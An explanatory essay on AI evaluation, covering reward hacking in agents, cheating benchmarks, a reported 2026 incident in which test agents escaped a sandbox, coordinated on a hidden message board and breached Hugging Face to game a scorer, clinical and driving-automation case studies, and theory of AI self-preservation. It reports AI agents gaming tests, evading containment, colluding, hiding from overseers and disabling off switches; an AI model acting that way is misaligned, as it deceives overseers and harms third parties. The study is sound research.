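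The robot gains from covering messes instead of cleaning them only when there are at least two, and the gain grows with the amount of cleaning it avoids. With one mess, it loses 0.5 points either way.

Some of the remedies that Amodei and colleagues proposed work poorly with these numbers. Capping the maximum reward helps little, because a covered camera earns the same reward as a clean office. Adding cameras helps, but it takes many of them. If each camera sees the whole room and covering it loses 0.5 points, covering ten cameras scores the same as cleaning, so at least eleven are needed to make cleaning score higher.

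Random inspections could also work. If someone inspects the office one day in ten, the fine for a covered camera has to be more than 45 points, since 0.1 × 45 equals the 4.5 points the robot gains by covering it. But a robot that could tell when an inspection was coming would uncover the camera for the day. Amodei and colleagues raised a similar worry about "trip wires", vulnerabilities that engineers plant to catch a system exploiting them. A capable agent might recognise the trap, avoid it and cheat elsewhere.

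The example explains how reward hacking can arise, but its robot covers the camera only because someone chose numbers that give it more reward for doing so. The example can't show how often real objectives have such loopholes, how often real systems find them, or which remedy would work reliably, so researchers needed experiments to find out.

### From a boat race to research tasks

In December 2016, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described a well-known demonstration in *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild*. OpenAI had trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course instead of for progress towards the finish. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle endlessly, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but on average it scored about 20 per cent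 more than human players.

The boat behaved much like the hypothetical cleaning robot, but it was a real system that had learned its behaviour. Still, it was one agent in one game, and anyone watching the screen could see the fault. Amodei and colleagues had written that developers of simple systems could often correct such problems without much harm.

By 2025 the systems under test were AI agents, which use large language models to plan a task, write and run code, and decide what to do next based on the results. METR, a non-profit that measures what such agents can do, published *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* that June. It reported that OpenAI's o3 had gamed its scoring in about 30 per cent of attempts at RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks. On HCAST, a larger and more varied set of software tasks, o3 did so in less than 1 per cent of attempts.

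METR suggested that the difference arose because agents could read the whole scoring program on RE-Bench but usually could not on HCAST. Reward hacking would have seemed rare to evaluators who used only HCAST and routine to those who used only RE-Bench. The rate depends on the tasks as well as the model, so quoting it for the model alone is misleading.

METR also asked o3 ten times whether the user had intended such behaviour, and it answered no every time. This makes it hard to blame the cheating on a misunderstanding of the task. *BAITBENCH* (2026) notes METR's finding that telling a model not to cheat reduced cheating only in narrow settings.

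### Tests built to catch cheating

METR had come across reward hacking while measuring something else, but other researchers built tests for it. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave agents programming problems in a setting where they could easily cheat, either by writing a program that stored the expected answers to the tests or by editing the test files. The researchers found explicit reward hacking by two commercial coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code.

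Gabor and colleagues compared several ways of detecting reward hacking. One was to run the finished program on extra tests that the agent had never seen, which a program with stored answers should fail. These tests added very little, perhaps because a legitimate program with a bug can fail them too. Using another language model to judge the agent's work was highly effective in unambiguous cases.

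Another benchmark, ImpossibleBench, contains coding tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating, so every pass counts as a cheat and scoring is simple. But Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) object in *CheatBench* that an agent faced with contradictory tests may reasonably conclude that the tests are broken, repair them and tell the user. Evaluators need to know what the user expected before they can call something cheating.

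Phan and colleagues, most of them at the Center for AI Safety, therefore built their benchmark from tasks that seem possible and make it clear that the agent should do its own work. Each task also contains a clue to a way of cheating. In one, the agent has to use visual details to work out where a photograph was taken, but the image's metadata points to a file with the coordinates. The agent is counted as cheating if it tries to open the file, but not if it only notices the clue. This design is similar to the trip wires that Amodei and colleagues suggested ten years earlier.

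They tested nine agents on ten categories of task. The overall cheating score, an average across the categories, ranged from 11.2 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9 per cent for xAI's Grok 4.7. This score is not strictly the share of tasks on which an agent cheated, because one category, the tendency to agree with the user, measures shifts in the agent's estimates.

Scores varied widely by category. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol did not cheat on any of the software engineering tasks, where the answer was available in the project's history, but it cheated in every episode of creative writing and professional knowledge work. Its overall score was 71.9 per cent. A test of its coding alone would have found no cheating. Phan and colleagues warn that a low score shows only that an agent did not take the opportunities they had planted.

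Small changes in wording also affected how often agents cheated. When Phan and colleagues repeated another group's chess experiment, they changed one sentence to ask the agent to show its ability against "other players" rather than to beat the best chess algorithms, and cheating fell sharply. Adding "Don't cheat!" or telling the agent to submit its own work could reduce cheating substantially but did not reliably prevent it. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more after being told to do its own work.

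Agents that said they suspected a test of their honesty did not cheat less. In one protein-design task, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it should not look at a colleague's submitted designs, then opened them in its next step. These tests gave no evidence for the 2016 worry that a capable agent would recognise a trap and avoid it, though an agent might recognise a trap without writing about it.

Phan and colleagues found that earlier models cheated less on matched tasks, even when they had found the opportunity. This fits the expectation that reward hacking would become more common as agents grew more complex. But Claude Opus 5.5, one of the newest models, had the lowest cheating score, so newer models do not necessarily cheat more.

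*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, November 2026) looked more closely at what triggers the behaviour. Gui ran each agent three times on each of 20 difficult tasks from three large software projects. He had removed the real solutions from the projects' histories and blocked internet access, so the agents could not find them, but nearly every model still tried. The agents usually began with an honest attempt and searched the project's history when that stalled. Some went on to search the rest of the machine. Attempts to cheat were rare on easy problems and most common on the hardest.

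The cleaning robot also gains more from cheating when there is more to clean, and a similar calculation applies to coding. Suppose that passing the hidden tests earns 1 point and that searching for the answer succeeds half the time. An agent then scores higher on average if it works honestly on easy problems, which it can solve that way 95 per cent of the time, and searches for the answer on hard ones, where honest work succeeds only 20 per cent of the time.

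But the calculation does not explain why agents kept searching where no answer existed. Gui thinks they learned the habit in training environments where designers had left answers accessible, and that it is not a sign of intelligence. That is plausible, but an agent cannot know that a search will fail until it has tried, and Gui did not compare models trained with and without leaked answers. He also deliberately chose hard tasks, so his results are weak evidence of how often agents cheat in ordinary work.

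If his explanation is right, developers could reduce the fault by fixing flaws in their training environments. The cleaning robot example doesn't suggest this remedy, because the robot chooses the higher of two scores regardless of what it learned before.

### How cheating upset a measure of ability

Reward hacking also makes it harder to measure how capable a model is. One widely used measure is METR's time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. Forecasters use it to judge how quickly AI is improving.

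As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the organisation first pays skilled professionals to do most of its tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an agent six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. In simplified form, the curve is

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the 50 per cent time horizon, and b says how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. If h is two hours and b is 1, the agent has an 80 per cent chance at a half-hour task and a 20 per cent chance at an eight-hour one.

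A two-hour time horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. It does not mean that an agent can do any two-hour job, because the tasks are mainly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and the human times are those of people new to the project. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks.

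The measure also relies on few long tasks. METR (2026) expanded its set to 228 tasks in January, 31 of which take people eight hours or more. Only five are designed to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder, and METR considers horizons above 16 hours unreliable.

With so few long tasks, a small number of doubtful runs can change the result a lot. Suppose an agent makes 30 attempts at very long tasks. It succeeds without cheating in 9, cheats in 12 and fails in 9. If the evaluators count cheating as failure, the success rate is 30 per cent (9 out of 30). If they count it as success, the rate is 70 per cent (21 out of 30). If they exclude the runs with cheating, it is 50 per cent (9 out of 18). The same runs could therefore give a 50 per cent horizon that is shorter than these tasks, longer than them, or about the same length.

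This happened in June 2026, when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested in the same way. In some cases the model obtained information about hidden tests or hidden solutions. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

| How METR treated cheating | 50 per cent time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
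| As failure, its standard method | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| By discarding those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | not stated |

METR did not regard any of these as a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure may understate the model's ability, because the model might have solved the task honestly if it had been unable to cheat. Counting it as success credits the model with work it did not do. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. As Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out, 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks, while 11.3 hours is about the same as the older Claude Opus 4.6's result.

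After cheating spoiled the independent measurement, METR had to rely more on figures from OpenAI, the company it was evaluating, to judge whether GPT-5.6 Sol was dangerous. It concluded that the model was not far ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had given it. OpenAI also had to approve the published report, although METR says this did not change its conclusions.

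METR found it somewhat reassuring that the cheating was so obvious, because if OpenAI and METR could detect it, they would probably also detect worse tendencies, such as a systematic pursuit of power. It added that a future model with much less visible misbehaviour could be more worrying, because it might have learned to hide it. Evaluators would then need to tell an honest model from one that hides its misbehaviour better, and METR thinks that tests before release cannot do this without deep access to a company's internal systems.

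### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, reward hacking during a test harmed another company. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, and had switched off some safeguards to see their full ability. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased research model. The agents were supposed to work separately in a sandbox, an environment cut off from the internet.

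According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents got around those controls and broke into the company's research systems and those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The report attributes much of the activity to the unreleased model and describes the attack as an unintended by-product of attempts to solve the test.

METR and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control, investigated separately. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) summarises both inquiries. Roughly 1,200 agents had found one another through an unauthorised message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Only a handful considered alerting OpenAI, and none did.

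The apparent motive was a better score. Redwood researcher Greenblatt (2026) writes that the agents found a general way to cheat on the test within four hours, then spent days trying to make the automatic scorer accept it. The attack grew out of this work. SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* quotes the investigators as saying that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer".

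This is the cleaning robot's fault on a much larger scale. The test was meant to measure skill at cyberattacks, but the agents worked on the program that measured it. Difficulty seems to have been a trigger here too. One agent acknowledged in a message that attacking outside systems was beyond the intended scope, but added, "task impossible, peers doing it".

The mention of peers is new, however. The robot in the example works alone and harms only the owner of the office. The example gives no reason to expect hundreds of agents to share their methods, or to break into another company's computers for information about a score. Amodei and colleagues did suggest using a sandbox to keep an agent away from its reward, and warned that careful engineering could not catch every bug. In this case the agents found a previously unknown vulnerability.

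The investigators inferred the motive from messages, and their record was incomplete. They spent six days on a narrow part of the episode and relied heavily on AI agents to read the data. These agents sometimes missed evidence or made confident errors. Agents had also altered parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators examined. OpenAI supplied about $400,000 in computing credits for the inquiry but did not pay the investigators.

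OpenAI slowed its development of new models while it strengthened its safeguards. *Path to Astra* (September 2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for models the company meant to deploy, and a longer hold on its largest planned training run, which it restarted on 28 August. The company also planned to isolate its research systems more tightly and monitor its models' written reasoning more closely. The same month, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* that the company had put off the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. The report concerned that model's own test results, so the breach may not have been the direct cause of the delay.

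People drew very different conclusions about larger dangers. Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026) reports that Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, said in November that the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI was "close to zero". It notes that this is his personal judgement and that measuring such failures does not establish how likely a future catastrophe is. The breach shows that agents can get past controls that a leading developer had relied on, but it does not prove Delangue wrong.

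Later that month California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, asking a court to make it change its practices and give up any profits from them. In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he rejects "science fiction fantasies of rogue AI systems" and blames a company culture that put growth ahead of safety. He alleges that the attack was one of 80 known incidents. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified.

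Agents from Google and xAI had even higher cheating scores on CheatBench than GPT-6 Sol, which supports OpenAI's point that the problem is widespread. But a developer that knows its agents tend to game their tests has more reason to isolate and watch them. According to OpenAI's own report, agents were already using the company's internal software to communicate in unexpected ways in May, two months before the attack.

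## Automated cars and clinical software: what evaluation of systems in use finds

When California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, he put much of the blame on the company's culture. US accident investigators had made a similar judgement about Uber seven years earlier, after one of its automated test cars killed a pedestrian.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024), a short paper written for a 2020 workshop, compares that crash and other real failures with the problems Amodei and colleagues listed in 2016. Raji and Dobbe wanted to know whether the list gave people adequate words for what goes wrong once an AI system is in use. They took three of its categories, found real cases that fitted each, and looked for what the category left out.

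Raji and Dobbe discuss the crash under safe exploration, which covers harm a system causes while it is still learning. Automated cars do much of this learning on public roads. Uber hired drivers to collect data in test cars, and Tesla used data from cars it had sold. Raji and Dobbe say both companies were in effect testing unfinished products on the public, and that people should have expected those products to fail. Lives therefore depended on the safeguards around the software.

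### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving system was travelling through Tempe, Arizona, at about 45 miles per hour. Its one operator was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency. A woman began pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the next few seconds from the car's data. This table is based on the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

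| Seconds before impact | Software's classification of the woman | Prediction or action |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still, not in the car's path |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle, then switching between unknown object and vehicle | Standing still or driving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still, then riding along the next lane |
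| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; car plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; software holds off braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Alert sounds and the car begins to slow gradually |

Each time the software changed its classification of the woman, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not detect that she was moving steadily across the road. WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* quotes the investigators' finding that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The software could sometimes predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk, but only after classifying the person as a pedestrian for long enough to measure their speed, and it never classified this woman as a pedestrian.

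The car had room to stop. Uber limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared, and 45 miles per hour is about 20 metres per second, so

stopping distance = speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration) = 20² ÷ (2 × 7) ≈ 29 metres

Uber also limited how suddenly the brakes could come on, which raised the stopping distance to roughly 42 metres. The car was about 74 metres from the point of impact 3.9 seconds before the crash, but just over 20 metres away when the software detected an emergency.

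Other safeguards could have prevented the crash or made it less severe. The Volvo came with collision warning and emergency braking, but Uber switched these off while its own system was driving. Uber's software waited a second before emergency braking because the company worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. It did not warn the operator during that second. If hard braking could no longer prevent a collision, the software slowed the car gradually instead of braking hard to soften the impact.

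That left the operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and up about one second before it. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the woman or hit her at a lower speed. Uber filmed its operators but rarely reviewed the recordings. It had also cut the number of operators in each car from two to one.

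The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment, its weak supervision of operators and its failure to guard against automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. It attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. Raji and Dobbe therefore overstate the finding when they call the safety culture the official cause, though the NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, expressed a similar view. In TTNews' *NTSB Slams Uber Self-Driving Car Unit's Safety Culture*, he describes the actions of both the software and the operator as "symptoms of a deeper problem".

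After the crash, Uber put a second operator back in its cars, monitored operators' attention in real time and let Volvo's emergency braking work alongside its own system. It also changed the software to keep an object's history after reclassifying it. The investigation had found faults in both the software and the company that Uber needed to fix.

### A car in Florida and a cancer adviser in Houston

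In May 2016, a Tesla Model S hit a truck near Williston, Florida, in a fatal crash. The car was on Autopilot, which steers and controls speed while the driver supervises. Raji and Dobbe recall that press reports focused on the system's failure to distinguish the truck's white side from the sky. The car did not slow down, sound a warning or apply its emergency brakes.

The driver could have overridden Autopilot at any moment, a property AI researchers call safe interruptibility, but he did nothing. The NTSB named over-reliance on automation among the main causes. Autopilot monitored how drivers handled the steering wheel to check that they were engaged, a method the NTSB judged ineffective. This driver's pattern of use suggested that he did not understand the system's limits. Engineers can test whether an override works on the car alone, but they have to study drivers to find out whether people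 will use it in time.

Raji and Dobbe illustrate scalable oversight, which concerns goals that people can seldom check in full, with a cancer adviser based on IBM's Watson. The M. D. Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent $62 million on it over five years. Privacy laws kept patients' records out of reach, so the adviser based its recommendations on official guidelines and journal articles, which were often too general to help in practice. It also adapted poorly to new evidence. In 2018 a breakthrough drug changed the guidelines for lung cancer after a trial with results from only 55 patients, four of whom had lung cancer. Raji and Dobbe say that Watson would not change its recommendations on the basis of four cases.

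The project ended before any doctor trusted the adviser enough to use it on patients. Raji and Dobbe attribute this to the faults they describe, but the article they cite for the project's end appeared in 2017, so the 2018 drug cannot have contributed.

They count harms from building a system as side effects, along with harms from what the system does. Developers of facial recognition collect millions of faces to train and test it, often violating people's privacy, and poorly paid workers label disturbing images. An engineer who thinks of side effects as a robot knocking over a vase would probably not look for either harm.

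Raji and Dobbe draw three lessons:

- Researchers should look for errors in how engineers specify, build, test and maintain a system, as well as for flaws in its theoretical design.
- They should check proposed safety problems against real cases, because a theoretical model can misrepresent how engineers make decisions and what other people do.
- They should consider an accident's effects on everyone involved, not only whether the system did what its designers intended, and affected people should have a real chance to object.

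Raji and Dobbe chose only a handful of cases, enough to show that the 2016 categories are incomplete but too few to show how often organisations, rather than software, cause accidents. The categories still had some use. Safe exploration, for example, raises a good question about Uber: what protects the public while a system is learning? Uber could have answered it only by examining its own operations, including what its operators did when nobody was checking.

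### Counting a sepsis model's false alarms

Accident investigations start from failures, so they cannot show how often a system fails. To calculate a failure rate, evaluators also need records of the times it worked. Hospitals keep such records, and researchers have used them to test a widely installed model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors can treat more successfully if they catch it early.

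Epic Systems, which supplies electronic health records, released its sepsis prediction model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Researchers outside the company then measured the model's AUC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that their results ranged from 0.47 to 0.83.

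*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) suggests some reasons for the poor results. For example, the model used antibiotics as a predictor, but a doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already. In 2022 Epic released a second version that addressed such criticisms and let each hospital adjust the model using its own past records.

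Wong and colleagues tested this version on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems between 2023 and 2025. They proceeded as follows:

1. They ran both versions on the same patients, but staff saw alerts only from the new one.
2. They identified the patients who had sepsis using standard clinical criteria, which combine signs of a suspected infection with worsening organ function.
3. They discarded any score the model gave after a patient had met those criteria, since it could no longer predict anything.
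4. They set the alert threshold at each site so that the model caught 60 per cent of cases, then counted how many alerts were right.

Epic had reported an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86 for the new version from its own tests at three sites. Wong and colleagues measured 0.82 to 0.92, which broadly supports the company's claim. The old version scored 0.65 to 0.84 on the same patients.

But a good AUC does not tell a hospital how many alarms its nurses will have to answer. At the University of Michigan, 41 of every 1,000 patients in the analysis developed sepsis, and the model flagged 60 per cent of them, or about 25. Only 13 per cent of its alerts were right, so finding those 25 patients meant alerts for about 190 (25 ÷ 0.13), of whom some 165 did not develop sepsis. The same calculation for all four systems gives these approximate counts:

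| Per 1,000 patients | Developed sepsis | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Share of alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 41 | 25 | 16 | 165 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 64 | 38 | 26 | 110 | 26% |
| Emory | 35 | 21 | 14 | 63 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 18 | 11 | 7 | 43 | 20% |

The new version is still an improvement. When Wong and colleagues set the old one to catch the same 60 per cent of cases, only 7 to 14 per cent of its alerts were right.

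The table counts each patient once, but the model recalculates its scores every 15 minutes and can raise an alarm repeatedly. Staff at Michigan would have had to check 69 high scores for every patient who would develop sepsis within the next four hours.

The 60 per cent figure also leaves out some patients. On Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from the first hour if no blood count was available, and excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis during that time. These patients made up 30 per cent of the sepsis cases at Michigan. If they count as missed, the model caught only about 42 per cent of all sepsis cases there.

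Hospitals cannot rely on one another's settings. The threshold score needed to catch 60 per cent of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory, so Emory's setting would have missed many more cases at Michigan. Wong and colleagues advise hospitals to test the model on their own patients and to silence repeated alerts. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version of the model, but more than 100 organisations still used the original.

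At the four sites, correct alerts typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians first acted as though they suspected sepsis. That leaves time to help, but the study did not compare patients whose doctors received alerts with patients whose doctors did not, so it does not show whether the alerts saved lives.

### An AI adviser in Nairobi's clinics

Korom, Kiptinness and their co-authors made such a comparison in Kenya, at clinics run by the company Penda Health. Most patients there see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check a clinician's notes during the visit, but the clinician makes all the decisions. The tool shows a green tick if it finds no problem, a yellow bell if it has advice the clinician may want to read, and a red warning that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.

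*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers 39,849 visits to 15 Penda clinics between January and April 2025. Penda gave an AI decision-support tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each clinic. A panel of 108 physicians then rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

Once the tool was fully in use, clinicians who had it made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors. That is roughly 290 diagnostic errors per 1,000 visits instead of 345, and 495 treatment errors instead of 570. The raters still found a treatment error in about half of all visits with the tool.

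Patients did not report a clear benefit. Eight days after the visit, 3.8 per cent of those whose clinicians had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 per cent of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only about 39 per cent of patients answered the follow-up call. Patients' reactions may also be a poor guide to the quality of care, since those given inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek help elsewhere than those given only appropriate ones.

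Much depended on how Penda introduced the tool. An earlier version gave advice when clinicians clicked a button, which they did in only about 60 per cent of visits. The new version ran automatically, but many clinicians ignored it at first. 35 to 40 per cent of visits ended with a red warning unresolved, both in the group with the tool and in the group without it, where Korom and colleagues could measure this because the tool ran silently.

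Penda then recruited respected clinicians at each clinic to promote the tool, coached those who ignored it and showed each clinician how they compared with their colleagues. Unresolved warnings fell to 20 per cent among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40 per cent among the others. The reduction in treatment errors grew from 4.3 per cent in the first month to 12.7 per cent in the following weeks. Coaching may not explain all of the improvement, because Penda had also made the tool faster and adjusted its warnings during the first month, but the underlying model was the same throughout.

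OpenAI paid for the study, employed several of its authors, took part in the analysis and reporting, and chose the physicians who rated the notes. The raters did not know which group they were judging, so they could not easily favour the product. A more serious problem is that they judged written notes, and the tool encouraged clinicians to write longer ones, so some of the apparent improvement in care may have been an improvement in writing. Ratings by OpenAI's own models generally showed larger benefits than the physicians' ratings did. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that this could be a case of Goodhart's law, since clinicians had been revising their notes to meet a similar model's criteria.

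### A trial of whether patients recovered

In GeekWire's *PATH launches landmark AI study in Africa*, Bilal Mateen of the health organisation PATH said a further trial of the tool would test whether fewer patients return with unresolved symptoms, need emergency admission or die. He said he did not yet know the answer.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues published the results in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026). They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at Penda's 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult between April and July 2025, and followed their patients for 14 days. Kenyan family physicians, who did not know which group a patient was in, decided which cases counted as treatment failures.

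Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients whose clinicians had the tool (about 22 per 1,000) and 94 of 4,654 whose clinicians did not (about 20 per 1,000). After adjusting for differences between clinics and between clinicians, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the tool prevented five failures per 1,000 patients. The plausible range was 13 fewer failures to one more, so this result too could be due to chance.

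The adjustment may have reversed the direction of the result because the two groups' patients were spread unevenly across the clinics. Clinicians with the tool saw 1,088 of the 1,489 patients at one clinic and 90 of the 675 at another. If treatment fails more often at some clinics for reasons unrelated to AI, the raw totals mix the effect of the clinic with the effect of the tool.

Agweyu and colleagues planned the trial to detect a fall in failures by half, from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. The result makes a benefit that large unlikely, but a smaller one is still possible. They would have needed more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in hospital admissions and deaths.

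Reviewers were more likely to find an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan in notes that clinicians wrote with the tool. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* emphasises this improvement in its headline, although the trial's main measure was treatment failure. The rate of correct antibiotic use, one of the more direct measures of care, did not differ clearly between the groups.

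Poor advice does not seem to explain the lack of a clear benefit. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the tool's red warnings and rated 92 per cent as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4 per cent as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. But clinicians fully followed only a fifth of them, and this time nobody offered incentives to use the tool. The trial also began four days after the earlier study ended, so some clinicians in the comparison group may already have learned from AI Consult, which would make the tool's effect look smaller.

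This trial was more independent of OpenAI. The Gates Foundation paid for it, and OpenAI had no part in its design or analysis, though it had given Penda computing credits and technical advice while Penda developed the tool.

Individual clinicians report more dramatic cases. Michigan Public (2026) reports that Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, heard a whoosh through her stethoscope while examining an infant. She credits AI Consult with helping her recognise a possible heart defect, which a specialist confirmed, and says she would have missed it on any other day. A trial that followed patients for two weeks might not have counted such a miss as a failure, because the child could have seemed well until much later. But clinicians are more likely to remember a case like this than the many visits in which the tool made no difference.

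### Why tests before release predict so little

The Nairobi studies help explain the "evaluation gap" that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes. Before the first study, Penda's staff reviewed 100 cases handled by the earlier version of AI Consult, rating 85 of its answers good or outstanding and none unsafe. Nothing in the review suggested that the answers were wrong, but favourable ratings could not ensure that clinicians would ask for advice or act on it.

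Penda's staff watched clinicians at work and found that the later version slowed down when many of them used it at once, which tests of that version had not revealed. They also found that some clinicians wrote up their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine, too late for a warning about the prescription.

A simple calculation shows how a good model can have a small effect:

share of errors prevented = share the tool catches × share of warnings clinicians act on × share of those actions that come in time

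In a hypothetical example, suppose a tool catches 80 per cent of errors, clinicians act on 20 per cent of its warnings, and half of those actions come in time. The tool then prevents 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 8 per cent, of errors. A tool that caught every error would raise this only to 10 per cent. If clinicians acted on 60 per cent of the original tool's warnings, it would prevent 24 per cent. A test of the tool alone measures only the share of errors it catches, and the other two shares depend on the clinic.

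### What a scenario about AGI would have added

An AGI scenario would have been almost no help with the decisions in these cases. Uber had to decide whether one operator per car was enough and whether to leave Volvo's automatic emergency braking on. Hospitals had to choose an alert threshold, and Penda had to persuade busy clinicians to read warnings. The answers would have been the same whether human-level AI was ten years away or two hundred, so the critics of long-range work are right about decisions like these.

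A less ambitious kind of scenario would have helped Uber a great deal, such as a person crossing the road away from a crosswalk while the operator looks at a phone. Safety engineers routinely work through such scenarios for a particular machine, and the NTSB criticised Uber for not assessing its risks adequately.

One question that long-range researchers ask, whether people can supervise systems that outperform them, bears on these cases. In the Nairobi trial, experts judged that clinicians' responses to the red warnings were unjustified in 72 per cent of cases. If the tool's advice is usually better than the clinician's judgement, giving the clinician the final say may harm some patients, but it also protects others from the tool's occasional bad advice. Thinking about much more capable systems makes this trade-off easier to see, but discovering it did not require considering AGI, since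 researchers were already studying how people over-rely on automation in the 1990s.

### Harms too rare or too new to measure

Past records can also be falsely reassuring. In the ten years before the Uber crash, no pedestrian had been killed or injured on that stretch of road.

A successful trial also cannot rule out rare harms. If none of n patients suffers a given harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n, at 95 per cent confidence. Agweyu and colleagues' reviewers attributed no serious harm to AI Consult among the 4,693 patients whose clinicians used it, so the rate could be as high as 3 ÷ 4,693, or roughly 1 in 1,560. Penda handles about 400,000 visits a year. If all its clinicians used the tool, that rate would mean serious harm to about 250 patients a year.

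Evaluation is also slow compared with AI development. The trial treated its last patients in July 2025, and by the time its results appeared a year later, OpenAI had gone from GPT-4o to GPT-5.6 Sol. Agweyu and colleagues describe their findings as a benchmark for one moment, not a fixed estimate of what such tools can do. A newer model might give better advice, or make different mistakes that clinicians find harder to notice.

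AI Consult could only advise clinicians, who decided whether to act on the advice. Its results provide little evidence about a system that orders tests and medicines itself, and none about one that tries to stop clinicians from overruling it. Researchers cannot measure how such a system behaves in a clinic until a clinic uses one.

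## The prediction that AI systems would resist being switched off

Years before anyone built AI Consult, theorists predicted that more capable systems would try to prevent people from interfering with them. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argues that an AI system with a harmless goal can still be harmful. He argues that sufficiently advanced systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will appear unless designers explicitly counteract them. One such drive is self-protection.

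Self-protection is an example of an instrumental goal, one that a system pursues because it helps to reach another goal. Russell illustrates it with a robot sent to fetch coffee. The robot can foresee that it will not deliver the coffee if someone switches it off on the way, and it chooses the action most likely to get the coffee delivered. If it can make a shutdown less likely, for instance by disabling its off switch, it will therefore do so unless this would reduce its chance of delivering the coffee more than it increases it.

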